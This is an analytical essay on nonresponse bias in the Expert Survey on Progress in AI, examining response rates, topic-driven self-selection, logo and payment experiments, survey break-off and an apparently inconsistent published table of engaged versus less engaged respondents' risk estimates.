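Among the respondents, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%. (Nearly all of them answered this question, so the calculation can treat the 2,778 as complete.) Suppose that the true share among everyone invited was 30%. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the true share, which gives 0.458 here. The error is 0.08. Hence

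ρ = 0.08 / (2.38 × 0.458) ≈ 0.073

Most researchers would call a correlation of 0.073 negligible. It would arise if 19% of the worried people had responded and 13% of the others. AI Impacts could not have noticed this difference from the responses alone. The maximum possible correlation in this example is 0.64, which would require every respondent to be worried.

Yet it is about ten times as large as the correlation that chance would typically produce in a random sample from a list of this length. The usual 95% confidence interval around the 38% would run from about 36% to 40%, nowhere near the true 30%. Meng expresses the damage as an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample, with everybody answering, that would typically be as far off:

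effective sample size ≈ [n / (N − n)] / ρ²

In this example it is 0.177 / 0.0054, or about 33 people. This is just another way of describing an error of eight points. An error of that size is acceptable for finding out whether concern is common or rare, but too large for finding out whether the share is 36% or 40%.

Meng's more famous examples do not apply directly to ESPAI. In data from the 2016 American presidential election, he found a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a survey. With that correlation, 2.3 million answers, or 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400. In the ESPAI example, a correlation of 0.005 would shift the result by only half a point, because 15% of the people on the list answered, which makes the middle term of the formula much smaller.

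This doesn't mean that ESPAI is better protected against selection. Suppose half of a population holds a view, and those people are twice as likely to answer a survey as the rest. Any survey of that population will show 67% holding the view. The data defect correlation would be about 0.01 in a survey that gets answers from 250,000 of America's 255 million adults, and about 0.14 in one that gets answers from 2,778 of 18,459 researchers, but the error is the same in both. The ratio of the two groups' response rates is therefore a safer guide to selection than the size of the correlation.

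A more basic problem, which Meng acknowledges, is that nobody can estimate ρ from the sample itself, because everyone in the sample responded. In the American cases, elections and vaccination records eventually showed the true figures, but no record exists of what all AI researchers think about extinction. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, adds that the framework leaves out errors other than sampling bias and that no single number can establish whether a survey is suitable for every purpose. That criticism applies with some force to ESPAI, where a change of wording moved the median from 5% to 10%.

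### Testing the 60% rule

A commenter called "lilly" objected to ESPAI's response rate under AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter said there is a consensus that rates below about 70% raise concerns about nonresponse bias, and that at 15% one "really cannot rule this out". They cited the policies of two medical journals, *JAMA*, which asks for more than 60%, and the *BMJ*, which asks for more than 65%, and were unwilling to change their mind much because of the survey.

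A journal with *JAMA*'s rule would have rejected the standard survey in Pew's 1997 comparison, which had a response rate of 36.0%, and accepted the rigorous one, which had a rate of 60.6%, although their answers differed by only about two points on average. It would also have accepted a Belgian health survey that the National Research Council describes. That survey had a response rate of 61.4%, but its estimate of how many people were in poor health was 19% lower than that of the census, which 96.5% of people answered.

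Response-rate thresholds offer some protection against bias. A ten-point difference between respondents and nonrespondents causes a bias of 8.5 points at a 15% response rate, but only four points at 60%. A journal editor who can't investigate every questionnaire might reasonably want that protection. But a threshold also gives organisers an incentive to raise the rate in the easiest way, by pursuing the people who were already most likely to answer, and this need not reduce the bias at all. Pressing reluctant people can also bring in less reliable answers. The National Research Council cites work by Fricker and Tourangeau on two American household surveys, in which the quality of some answers fell as people's likelihood of not responding rose.

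Under the United States government's more sensible rule, an agency that expects a response rate below 80% has to analyse the survey for nonresponse bias, but it doesn't have to discard the results. By that standard, every survey of AI researchers needs such an analysis.

A strict 60% rule would also leave very little evidence, since none of the large surveys of the profession has come close to meeting it. The critic's impression that researchers are not very worried came from conversations with two computer science professors. Grace asked why that would be a less biased source, and the critic readily admitted that other people had little reason to be persuaded by it. Anyone who sets the surveys aside faces the same problem, because impressions formed among friends and colleagues have no response rate and probably come from a more biased selection of people.

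The critic's better argument was that researchers who aren't very concerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently from those who responded. This argument doesn't depend on any response-rate threshold, but it needs separate evidence that researchers' opinions were linked to whether they responded.

The critic also suggested inviting 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and paying them more. If 30% answered, there would be 1,200 responses, and the margin of error around a figure of 38% would be 2.7 points instead of 1.8. That is a small loss of precision if the extra effort brings in people with different views, and Bradley and colleagues' results support spending money on the quality of a sample before its size. But 70% of the people invited would still be missing, and as Pew found with volunteering, a higher response rate can leave the original bias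 almost unchanged.

### What a reader can conclude from 15%

A 15% response rate is not evidence that AI researchers are more or less worried than the ESPAI results suggest. Someone who dismisses the results because of the rate alone is assuming that the researchers who responded have different views from those who didn't, which the rate can't establish.

AI Impacts defends its 15% response rate as normal for a large survey, but a normal rate doesn't establish that the results are accurate. If researchers who are worried about AI are more likely to answer questionnaires about it, every survey of the profession could have the same bias.

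The published margins of error are too narrow because they cover only chance. Pew's experience suggests errors of a few points for opinions that have little to do with the decision to respond, but errors could be 10 points or several times that for anything closely related to it. These figures may not apply to AI researchers. Researchers are much more alike in education and occupation than the general public, which removes some of the usual sources of bias, but people have stronger feelings about their own work than about most things pollsters ask about.

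How much nonresponse bias matters depends on the claim. In the 2023 survey, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. An error of eight points would turn that majority into a minority, so a claim about "most AI researchers" is sensitive to bias. It is safer to claim that a substantial minority put the chance at 10% or more, because 38% of respondents did so, and the same error would still leave 30%. The error would be much larger only if researchers' views on AI risk were strongly correlated with their decision to take part, which depends partly on what they knew about the survey when they were invited.

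## Checking whether the topic drew in the worried or put off the sceptical

A survey's topic can bias its results if the people invited know or guess what it is and react according to their views. Researchers who worry about AI might take part in ESPAI because they want its risks to get more attention. Sceptics might stay away because they think the subject gets too much attention already. Both reactions would make the field look more worried than it is. (The opposite is possible too, since a sceptic might take part in order to register disagreement.)

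### Leverage and salience

Survey methodologists explain such reactions with leverage-salience theory. Groves, Singer and Corning (2000) argued in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* that the same feature of a survey affects different people differently. A feature's leverage is how much it matters to a person and whether it makes them more or less willing to take part. Its salience is how prominent it is when that person decides.

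Suppose a payment adds two points to everyone's willingness to take part and the time needed subtracts one. The topic of extinction adds three points for a worried researcher and subtracts three for a sceptic who finds it a distraction. If the invitation names the topic, the worried researcher's willingness is +4 and the sceptic's is −2. If it leaves the topic out, both are at +1. Hiding the topic can therefore remove this source of bias without changing anyone's opinion of it.

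Groves, Presser and Dipko tested the theory experimentally in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004). They combined five survey topics, samples from five populations with known characteristics related to those topics, and two incentive conditions. They expected that people would cooperate more often when a topic interested them, that money would narrow the gap between interested people and everyone else, and that the gap would distort the survey's main results. *The presentation of a web survey nonresponse and measurement error* cites the experiment and 1978 work by Heberlein and Baumgartner as evidence that interest in a topic raises response. People's interest in AI risk is probably correlated with their estimate of that risk, so selection by interest could bias the answers to ESPAI's extinction questions.

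Keusch, in *The role of topic interest and topic salience*, cites a finding by Tuten (1997) that interest in the topic named in the subject line strongly influences whether people open an email or delete it unread. Keusch also cites a German study in which 92% of 2,000 respondents called an interesting topic an important or very important reason for taking part in a survey, though that figure excludes people who never answer surveys. Singer, in *Toward a benefit cost theory of survey participation*, reports that people willing to take part in a survey also mentioned wanting their opinions to be heard.

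Hiding a survey's topic can bring in people the topic would have put off. *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* describes an experiment in which McGregor and colleagues (2022) got a higher response rate when they did not tell people that a survey had political content.

### What an invited researcher could see

ESPAI's organisers also did not mention risk in their 2023 emails, which gave the subject as "the future of AI progress". Recipients could see the offer of $50, the names of some organisers, their affiliations (the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the University of Bonn) and links to earlier waves.

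The phrase largely hides the questions about risk, but it still reveals that the survey involves forecasting. Researchers who regard predictions about AI as guesswork could therefore delete the email, and they may well be sceptical about extinction too.

Recipients would have learned little about extinction risk from the links. According to AI Impacts, one led to the abstract of the 2016 paper, which is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones, and the other led to a page of 2022 results that takes a while to get to extinction. But some recipients would already have known about the survey. The 2016 paper was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, and Grace and colleagues concede that recipients were "increasingly likely" to know the survey, because it had received a lot of public attention and many researchers had already taken it.

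Nobody knows how many people recognised the survey. In the 2024 wave, four respondents out of 1,580 mentioned Katja Grace by name in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her. The survey did not ask about this, so the true number is probably higher. The count also leaves out anyone who recognised her name and deleted the email. Asking at the end of the survey whether people had heard of it before would be an easy way to measure recognition, at least among respondents.

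AI Impacts argues that recognition of its name can't have mattered much, because the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was already 5% in 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of the group. This is weaker evidence than it seems. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% while opinions around it move a lot. Between 2022 and 2023, the share giving at least 10% fell by ten percentage points, but the median did not change.

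A comparison between regions is more persuasive. AI Impacts expects people who studied in the United States to recognise its name more often than people who studied in Asia. If recognition had drawn more worried people into the survey, those who studied in the United States should have given higher probabilities of extinction. On the extinction questions, the median was 10% for respondents who had studied in Asia and 5% for those who had studied in North America. Opinions might differ between the regions for other reasons, which could mask an effect of recognition.

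Even when an invitation hides the topic, the sample isn't neutral, because other features of the request affect who takes part. Vael Gates, who interviewed AI researchers while a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, also left AI safety out of the invitation, though it gave a question about the "largest benefits and risks of AI" as an example. Gates recalled that the response rate among NeurIPS and ICML authors was usually under 5%, and thought this tilted the sample towards "friendly, sociable people who wanted to talk about their work", or people who wanted the money and had the time. Selecting for friendliness is probably better than selecting for worry, because friendliness seems less likely to be related to a person's views on extinction.

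Organisers can also respond to individual objections. Schaeffer, Garbarski and colleagues (2013) describe how researchers train interviewers to fit their replies to each person's concerns. A mass email can't do that, but ESPAI's organisers invited questions in an announcement before the survey and discussed concerns with the researchers who wrote back. This may have persuaded a few sceptics to take part.

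### The 2022 trial of logos and affiliations

In 2022 AI Impacts varied the logos and affiliations in its survey invitations. The options were Oxford; the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford centre that studied existential risk; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that had warned about AI for years; AI Impacts itself; and none. Before reminders, each combination of logos had a response rate of 8% to 9%. Response rates varied more by affiliation. They were especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford with FHI, which AI Impacts attributes to chance.

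AI Impacts says this was not a careful experiment. To raise the response rate, it sent out tiny batches of invitations one after another, changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and concentrated on the versions that seemed promising. Even in a careful experiment with 200 people per logo, the difference between two response rates of about 8.5% would have a standard error of 2.8 points, so a true difference of five points could easily go unnoticed. Testing four logos on 1,000 people each would have used up nearly everyone invited that year and could still have missed a difference of two points. The low rate for Oxford with FHI is what one would expect if a link to existential risk put people off, but the batches were too small to show whether it did.

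The trial also compared response rates when it should have compared who responded. A logo could attract worried people and put off an equal number of others without changing the response rate.

| | No logo | Logo linked to AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Worried people who answer, of 200 | 17 | 34 |
| Other people who answer, of 800 | 68 | 51 |
| Response rate | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Worried share of respondents | 20% | 40% |

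The useful comparison is between the answers people gave under each logo. AI Impacts could still make a rough comparison for 2022 if it recorded who received which version. A future wave could make a proper one by assigning the logos at random and comparing answers to the extinction questions.

### People who opened the survey and left

Researchers who open the survey can learn more about its topic than they could from the invitation. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened it, or 15%, left without answering anything. They can have seen at most the first three pages of questions, because they had to give an answer to go further. Of these pages, only the third mentions human extinction. AI Impacts thinks many of the 492 left before reaching it, which is plausible, since people open links on their phones and forget about them. If the survey software recorded the last page each person saw,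 the organisers could check this.

These departures could have changed the results only to a limited extent. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 2,704 answered the question about the long-run outcome of HLMI, and about 1,563 of those gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. The other 566 either answered nothing or left before that question. The median for all 3,270 stays at 5% if at least half of them, or 1,635, would have given 5% or more. That requires only another 72 of the missing 566, or 13%, whereas 58% of those who answered gave at least 5%. The median would therefore fall only if almost all of the missing people were sceptics. The share giving at least 10% is less secure, as it would fall from 38% to about 31% if none of the missing people would have gone that high.

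Item nonresponse gives even less cause for concern. The question people skipped most often was about when machines will be able to do an AI researcher's job, not about risk, and 90.3% of those who saw it answered. The outcome question was the only one people could not skip, so the fact that everyone who saw it answered is weak evidence. The direct questions about extinction are a fairer test because they were optional. They came near the end, and the three wordings together drew 2,637 usable answers, compared with 2,650 people who finished the survey, so hardly anyone who got that far declined to give a number.

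AI Impacts also argues from the low break-off rate that few researchers declined the invitation because they expected questions about extinction. If many had, many others should have left when they reached those questions, and few did. This argument works only if the vague invitation left most people who started the survey unprepared for the questions about risk, so that their reactions show how off-putting the questions are. It does not apply to people who knew the questions were coming and never opened the survey.

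People who have started the survey also have reasons to finish it. They have already spent some of the roughly 16 minutes it takes, and in 2023 they had been offered $50. Someone who would sit through a few objectionable questions for those reasons might still have ignored an email that promised a whole survey of them. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected to what he called "baseless speculation about human extinction". His case shows that some strong critics responded, and that low break-off does not mean people approved of the questions.

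### Whether the dropout calculation works for 2022

AI Impacts' worst case for 2023 moved the true median only to the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which was still 5%. The 2022 survey lost far more people, since only 536 of its 738 respondents finished. If the 202 who left were the least worried, the median for all 738 would be the 167th lowest of the 536 recorded answers, which is the 31st percentile. For the general question about extinction, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and an interquartile range of 19 points. The quartiles were probably 1% and 20%, since few people answer 19% or 21%, so the 31st percentile lies between 1% and 5%. For the question about losing control of AI, the same reasoning puts the worst-case median between 1% and 10%, compared with the recorded 10%. AI Impacts' reassurance about 2023 therefore doesn't apply to 2022.

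The worst case assumes that everyone who left was a sceptic, which is very unlikely. But the point at which people left the 2022 survey is a little suspicious. Each respondent received one of two questions about when machines will match human workers, and 663 people gave usable answers. Only 559 answered the question about outcomes, which gives human extinction as an example. So at least 104 people answered about timing but not about outcomes. In 2023, the survey had nearly four times as many respondents, but at most 74 of them did this.

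Some of the 104 may have quit because of the mention of extinction, because they disliked having to give five probabilities that add up to 100%, or because they ran out of patience. The 2023 survey mostly avoided this problem, so its results are safer to rely on. The medians on the extinction questions did not change between the two surveys, which suggests that break-off had not distorted the 2022 medians much.

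### How much respondents had already thought about AI

AI Impacts' strongest defence against the charge of selection comes from asking respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The five answers ranged from "very little" (e.g. "I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal" (e.g. "This has been a particular interest of mine"). Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", and 7.6% did so on a similar question about when HLMI will arrive.

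Nearly all people who work on AI safety would choose "a great deal", so the 10.3% who chose it is a rough upper limit on their share of the respondents. AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part, and a handful of people wrote to check that colleagues with an interest in safety had received an invitation. But there are too few safety researchers to produce the main result. Even if everyone who chose "a great deal" gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, 53% of the remaining respondents did too. The share giving at least a 10% chance could fall from 38% to 31% without the "a great deal" group, if everyone in it had given at least 10%.

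AI Impacts also looked at respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought. Their median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, while the median for those who had given it a lot or a great deal of thought was 9%. People who have barely considered a topic are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey because of it. So a surplus of people with a strong interest in AI risk can't explain the median of 5%, which stays the same when they are excluded.

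This does not settle how far the survey overrepresents engaged people. "A great deal" was only the top answer, and another 31% or so of respondents chose "a lot". The 10.3% also needs to be compared with the share among everyone invited. If 10.3% of all the invited researchers had a particular interest in the subject, they were no more likely to respond than the others. If only 3% did, more than half of them responded, compared with 14% of everyone else.

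A bigger weakness in the defence is that sceptics may have stayed away. Someone who finds talk of extinction silly may have thought very little about it for that reason, and may also decline a survey that seems likely to bring it up. Suppose that 1,000 of the invited researchers had thought little about the subject, and that 400 of them would give extinction at least a 5% chance while 600 would give it less. If 15% of the 400 and 7.5% of the 600 respond, the survey gets 60 answers of at least 5% and 45 lower ones. The median among these respondents is at least 5%, so AI Impacts' test would give the result it did, even though the median for all 1,000 is below 5%.

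Sceptics who have thought hard about the subject may be missing too. If so, the median of 9% among engaged respondents is also higher than the median among all engaged researchers. Grouping respondents by how much they have thought about the subject would not reveal this shortage of sceptics, although it can reveal an excess of enthusiasts.

### Two tables that cannot both be right

Grace and colleagues also compared how engaged and less engaged respondents answered the question about the long-run outcome of HLMI. They published two sets of figures, which are the same in the preprint and the journal version.

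| | Little or very little thought (621 people) | A lot or a great deal (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Share giving extremely good outcomes more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Share giving extremely bad outcomes more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for extremely good outcomes | 10% | 15% |
| Median for extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% |

These figures contradict each other. If 71% of the engaged respondents gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, their median for those outcomes must be above 10%, not 5%. If only 41% gave extremely good outcomes more than a 10% chance, the median for those can't be 15%.

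The shares also clash with the overall result. Of all 2,704 respondents, 38%, or about 1,028 people, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The table implies that about 211 of them were in the less engaged group and 790 in the engaged group. That leaves only about 26 among the other 970 respondents, most of whom had presumably given the subject "a moderate amount" of thought. It is hard to believe that this view was held by 34% of the less engaged group, 3% of the middle group and 71% of the engaged group.

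The most likely explanation is that the 41% and the 71% were swapped. If so, the engaged respondents' medians fit their shares, and the moderately engaged come out at 37%, between the 34% of the less engaged and the 41% of the engaged. The engaged respondents' median of 9% on the extinction questions also fits 41% better than 71%. One mismatch remains in the less engaged group, where 68% are above 10% but the median is exactly 10%. It disappears if "more than 10%" should read "at least 10%". This reconstruction rests on the published totals, but Grace and colleagues have made the anonymised answers public, and recounting them would settle the matter.

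The correction would greatly change the estimated effect of selection. The engaged group makes up about two-fifths of respondents. If it made up only a fifth of everyone invited, weighting it accordingly would cut the overall 38% to about 26% using the published figures, but only to about 37% with the two numbers exchanged. The 71% therefore needs checking before it is used as evidence either that informed researchers are alarmed or that alarmed researchers were more likely to respond.

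### Researchers who refused

A few researchers have publicly explained why they did not take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He said many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", as in previous years, and he objected to having to assume that HLMI will be built. Refusals like his cause bias because the reason for declining is closely related to what the survey measures. His remark about previous years suggests he already knew the survey, so the vague invitation could not have hidden its topic from him.

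Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey would attract junior people with fewer emails to answer, and people "keen to have their voices heard". Her stated reason was unrelated to extinction, but AI Impacts points out that someone who says they have no time might have found some if they had been more concerned about the subject.

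Tens of thousands of people received AI Impacts' 2024 link for explaining why they had not taken part, and 12 used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent what they thought such research would lead to. One expected advocacy for slowing AI down, and the other expected attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Both objections suggest someone less worried about extinction than the average respondent, though neither person gave a probability.

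AI Impacts takes this to mean that such objections could account for about 10% of nonrespondents, and adds that even this seems unlikely and would have little effect. That is right for the median. If 10% of the 2023 nonrespondents had refused for such reasons and would all have put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, while the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the share of everyone invited giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53%, so the median would still be at least 5%. But two out of 12 is 17%, and at that rate the share would be just under half, which would put the median below 5%.

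Twelve replies are too few to show which of those figures is right. Even if they were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 48%, and they were far from random. People with a principled objection are probably more willing than busy people to click a link and explain themselves, which would make opinion-based refusals look more common than they are. The reason for refusing also matters in practice, because a larger payment might have persuaded someone like Mitchell, who ignored the email as extra work, but probably not someone like Dietterich, who objected to the questions.

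## What paying respondents changes

Paying people gives them a reason to answer a survey that is largely unrelated to their opinions. Payment can therefore raise the response rate and weaken the link between opinion and response that causes nonresponse bias. Grace and colleagues had both aims when they offered $50 in 2023. But money appeals to some people more than others, so payment can also introduce its own bias.

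### How the form of payment matters

Prepaid incentives, which everyone invited receives with the request, usually raise response rates more than promised incentives, which people receive only if they answer. *The effect of incentives on response rates in interviewer mediated surveys* describes a review by Church of 38 studies, containing 74 comparisons between people who got an incentive and people who didn't. Money sent in advance raised response rates more than gifts did, while promises of either had no statistically significant effect. A common explanation is that people see money sent in advance as a gift and feel they should reciprocate, but see a promised payment as a wage and consider whether it is worth their time.

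In telephone surveys, too, paying respondents $5 in advance raised the response rate more than promising them payment. Singer, Van Hoewyk and Maher found this in experiments they ran between 1996 and 1998, described in *Incentives in random digit dial telephone surveys* (2007).

ESPAI promised respondents $50 on completion, and promised payments have a weaker record of raising response rates than prepaid ones. Prepaying $50 to all 18,459 working addresses would have cost up to $923,000. Prepaying $5 would have cost only about $92,000, but researchers might well have taken an unsolicited gift code for a phishing attempt. Gallup also suggests that paying afterwards may be justified in web surveys, where it doesn't require extra mailings.

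Larger payments bring in more people, but probably at a decreasing rate, so going from $50 to $100 should add fewer respondents than going from nothing to $50. The size of ESPAI's payment may explain why promising payment worked on AI researchers when it did so little in the studies Church reviewed. Many incentive experiments with the general public involve only a few dollars.

The timing and form of a payment can matter even when the total stays the same. *Evaluation of Offering an Electronic Gift Card and a Second Incentive* reports a web survey in which paying $2 at the start and $3 later produced a higher response rate and less nonresponse bias than paying $5 at the start. This held for cash but not for Amazon gift cards. Paying $2 first and $5 later, both in cash, gave the lowest cost per completed survey.

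Choosing a form of payment is a different decision from choosing whether to take part, so a lottery can be more popular than a guaranteed payment but less effective at raising response. Pforr (2015) found that cash raised people's propensity to respond more than lottery tickets did. In *Leaving Money on the Table*, Shurchkov (2025) let participants choose between a guaranteed gift card and a one-in-twenty chance of a $100 card, which is worth $5 on average, and more than twice as many chose the lottery. Shurchkov suggests that hassle was part of the reason. A $5 card is hardly worth the bother of claiming, but the hassle should matter less at $50. Almost 20% of Shurchkov's participants refused payment altogether.

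### The $50 experiment

Before the main mailing in 2023, ESPAI's organisers tested whether offering payment would raise the response rate among AI researchers. According to AI Impacts, they randomly assigned 1,003 of the 20,066 addresses to an offer of $50 and another 1,003 to no offer, and compared the two groups from October 11 to October 15. The group offered payment had a "substantially higher" response rate, so the organisers then offered $50 to everybody, including the people in the unpaid group.

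Grace and colleagues do not report the two response rates, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. If about 8% of the unpaid group responded, as in the first round of the 2022 survey, the difference between two groups of this size would have a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. A gap of less than about 2.4 points could easily have been chance, so "substantially" presumably means more than that.

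The trial covered only four days and one reminder. Payment may have only sped up responses from some people who would have answered a later reminder without it, in which case it raised the final response rate by less than the trial suggested. The organisers could have found out by leaving the unpaid group without an offer until the survey closed on October 24. If payment raised the response rate by five percentage points, doing so would have meant about 50 fewer responses.

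Comparing surveys can't replace the missing figures. UCL paid nothing and had a lower response rate than ESPAI, but it also sent fewer reminders and used an older list. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) invited 515 specialists in AI reliability and security and heard from 53, or about 10%. It apparently paid nothing, since it mentions an honorarium as an option for future rounds. Gates offered money for interviews and still got few replies.

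ESPAI's response rate was higher in 2022 (17%) than in 2023 (15%), although the organisers do not seem to have paid most respondents in 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) mentions no payment in its account of the methods, and AI Impacts told respondents at the start of the questionnaire that the study "may not benefit you personally". The two surveys differ in so many other ways that this comparison could easily obscure a sizeable effect of payment.

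### Whether $100 lowered the response rate

One critic wanted AI Impacts to survey a smaller sample and pay them more, suggesting $100 each. Katja Grace replied that she had tried this "last year", apparently meaning the 2022 wave, and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". The critic found this hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant, but Grace gave no figures.

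A $50 payment helped in 2023, so it would be surprising if offering $100 lowered the response rate. It is possible, though. An email from a stranger promising $100 for 15 minutes' work may look like a scam to researchers and spam filters, and some people who would do a colleague a favour may lose interest once it becomes a paid job.

Grace's informal trials in 2022 were also a poor test of whether payment raises response rates, because the batches were tiny and the invitations changed. Suppose $100 raises the initial response rate from 8.5% to 12%. A trial would need about 1,170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this, and the two groups together would be more than half of everyone contacted that year. With 100 people in each group, the paid group's response rate would be no higher than the unpaid group's about a quarter of the time.

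The claim would be much more credible if Grace published the number of invitations and responses for each offer and confirmed that she assigned the offers at random and that the emails were otherwise identical. Without those details, the claim is weak evidence against paying more.

### What each response cost

The 2023 survey took a median of 16 minutes, so the $50 payment works out to about $188 an hour. Paying all 2,778 respondents would have cost $138,900. The actual total was probably lower, because AI Impacts mentions spending $100,000 to pay 2,000 people. If those round numbers are right, more than a quarter of respondents received nothing. Some presumably refused the money, as many of Shurchkov's participants did, and others left early or could not receive it.

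Dividing the total by the number of respondents understates the price of raising the response rate, since many of the people paid would have answered for nothing. Let r₁ be the response rate with payment and r₀ the rate without it. If everyone who responds takes the money, then

cost per extra response = payment × r₁ / (r₁ − r₀)

With a $50 payment and a final response rate of 15%, each extra response cost $100 if the rate without payment would have been 7.5%, $150 if it would have been 10%, and $300 if it would have been 12.5%. The trial's unpublished results would help narrow this range.

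Another commenter objected that inviting 4,000 people under the critic's plan would cost $400,000, but it would cost that much only if everyone responded or the organisers paid in advance. The table compares several designs, using assumed response rates for all but the first. The margin of error is for a result of 38%.

| Design | Response rate | Responses | Maximum cost | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
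| 2023 ESPAI: 18,459 people, $50 promised | 15% | 2,778 | $138,900 | 1.8 points |
| 4,000 people, $100 promised, no extra response | 15% | 600 | $60,000 | 3.9 points |
| 4,000 people, $100 promised, response doubles | 30% | 1,200 | $120,000 | 2.7 points |
| 2,000 people, $200 promised, response doubles | 30% | 600 | $120,000 | 3.9 points |
| 4,000 people, $100 prepaid, response doubles | 30% | 1,200 | $400,000 | 2.7 points |

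The critic's plan would be cheaper than ESPAI even if the higher payment doubled the response rate, but it wouldn't reduce the bias much unless it brought in people with different views than the people who already respond.

### Who takes part for the money

Commenting on the announcement *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano argued that payment leaves less room for selection by opinion if it is a large part of why people respond. Grace and colleagues make a similar case and cite Marinescu and colleagues (2021), who found that incentives can reduce bias in online reviews of employers. People with strong feelings about their employer are presumably the most likely to write a review unprompted, just as people with strong feelings about AI may be the most likely to answer a survey about it.

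But a payment can double the response rate without reducing the bias. In the example below, 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI, so the true share is 20%. Without payment, 15% of the worried researchers and 5% of the others respond.

| | No payment | Payment adds 7 points to each group's rate | Payment doubles each group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried people who answer, of 200 | 30 | 44 | 60 |
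| Others who answer, of 800 | 40 | 96 | 80 |
| Response rate | 7% | 14% | 14% |
| Worried share of respondents | 43% | 31% | 43% |

In the middle column, payment reduces the bias because most of the extra respondents come from the larger, less interested group. In the last column, the worried are still three times as likely to answer as the others, so the bias is unchanged. Leverage-salience theory predicts something closer to the middle column, since money should matter most to people who are less interested in the topic, but Pforr found mixed results for the effect of incentives on nonresponse bias.

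Payment is also a stronger incentive for some researchers than for others. $188 an hour is far more than a doctoral student earns, but someone in industry who makes $500,000 a year for 2,000 hours' work already earns $250 an hour. Christiano accepted that payment could skew the sample towards academics and junior staff. People in industry responded less often than academics in 2023, though they might have done so without any payment. Comparing the two trial groups could help show whether the $50 widened the gap.

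Some researchers could not accept the money. Grace and colleagues offered $50 as a gift card, a prepaid Mastercard or a donation to one of 15 charities, but they warned in the invitation that people in some countries could choose only a donation. The company that handled the payments refused some respondents altogether. Employers' rules on outside income could also prevent researchers from accepting payment. The donation option probably helps with such rules, but it is a weaker incentive for anyone who wanted the $50 for themselves.

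If most respondents in 2022 were unpaid, payment could also have affected the trend. The share giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and a fall is what one would expect if payment brought in people who were less interested. Suppose that a third of the 2023 respondents took part only because they were paid, and that the rest were as worried as the 2022 respondents. Payment would then account for the whole fall if 18% of the people it brought in gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. That is far below 48%, so payment probably explains at most part of the fall.

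### Whether paid respondents answered differently

Grace and colleagues have not published a comparison of the answers from the paid and unpaid trial groups. Such a comparison would be valuable because it can reveal the opinions of the people who respond only for money. Imagine that 80 of 1,000 people respond without payment and that 36 of them (45%) are worried. In a paid group of the same size, 120 people respond and 48 (40%) are worried. Chance aside, the payment brought in about 40 extra people, of whom 12 were worried. That is only 30%. A five-point gap between the trial groups would therefore conceal a 15-point gap between people who answer for nothing and people who need paying. (The subtraction assumes that the offer of money doesn't put anyone off.)

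The 2023 trial was too small to measure this well. With groups of 80 and 120 respondents, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points. AI Impacts has suggested paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. Christiano also thought paying a smaller group more could help measure nonresponse bias. Such an experiment would need thousands of people to be informative.

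Payment might also attract people who rush through the questions. Prepaid money doesn't seem to have this effect, at least judging by the number of skipped questions, which it reduced or left unchanged in the telephone experiments by Singer and colleagues. This is only partly reassuring about ESPAI, because its payment was promised rather than prepaid, which gives people a reason to finish quickly.

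ESPAI's discarded answers give some indication of carelessness. Grace and colleagues threw out forecasts in which an event became less likely to have happened as more time passed, which is logically impossible. In 2023 they removed 555 of 17,793 answers for this reason (3.1%), compared with 92 of 5,218 in 2022 (1.8%). The share of incomplete answers also rose, from 1.5% to 3.2%. Paid respondents in a hurry would produce this pattern, but so might the researchers from the four added venues. Or payment may have kept people in the survey who would otherwise have given up, which would also help explain why a larger share of respondents finished in 2023 than in 2022.

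Careless answers that passed these checks could raise the mean on the extinction questions, because a random number between 0 and 100 is usually well above most researchers' answers. If 5% of the answers to the main extinction question were random, the mean of the rest would be 14.4% instead of the published 16.2%, and the median would still be 5%.

Outright fraud is less of a concern. Surveys that pay anyone who finds a public link can attract people who invent an identity or answer repeatedly. ESPAI's organisers sent private links to published authors, so a stranger would have had little chance to claim the $50. A professor could still have passed the email to a student, and the organisers would have had no easy way to tell.

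## Comparing people who answered with people who did not

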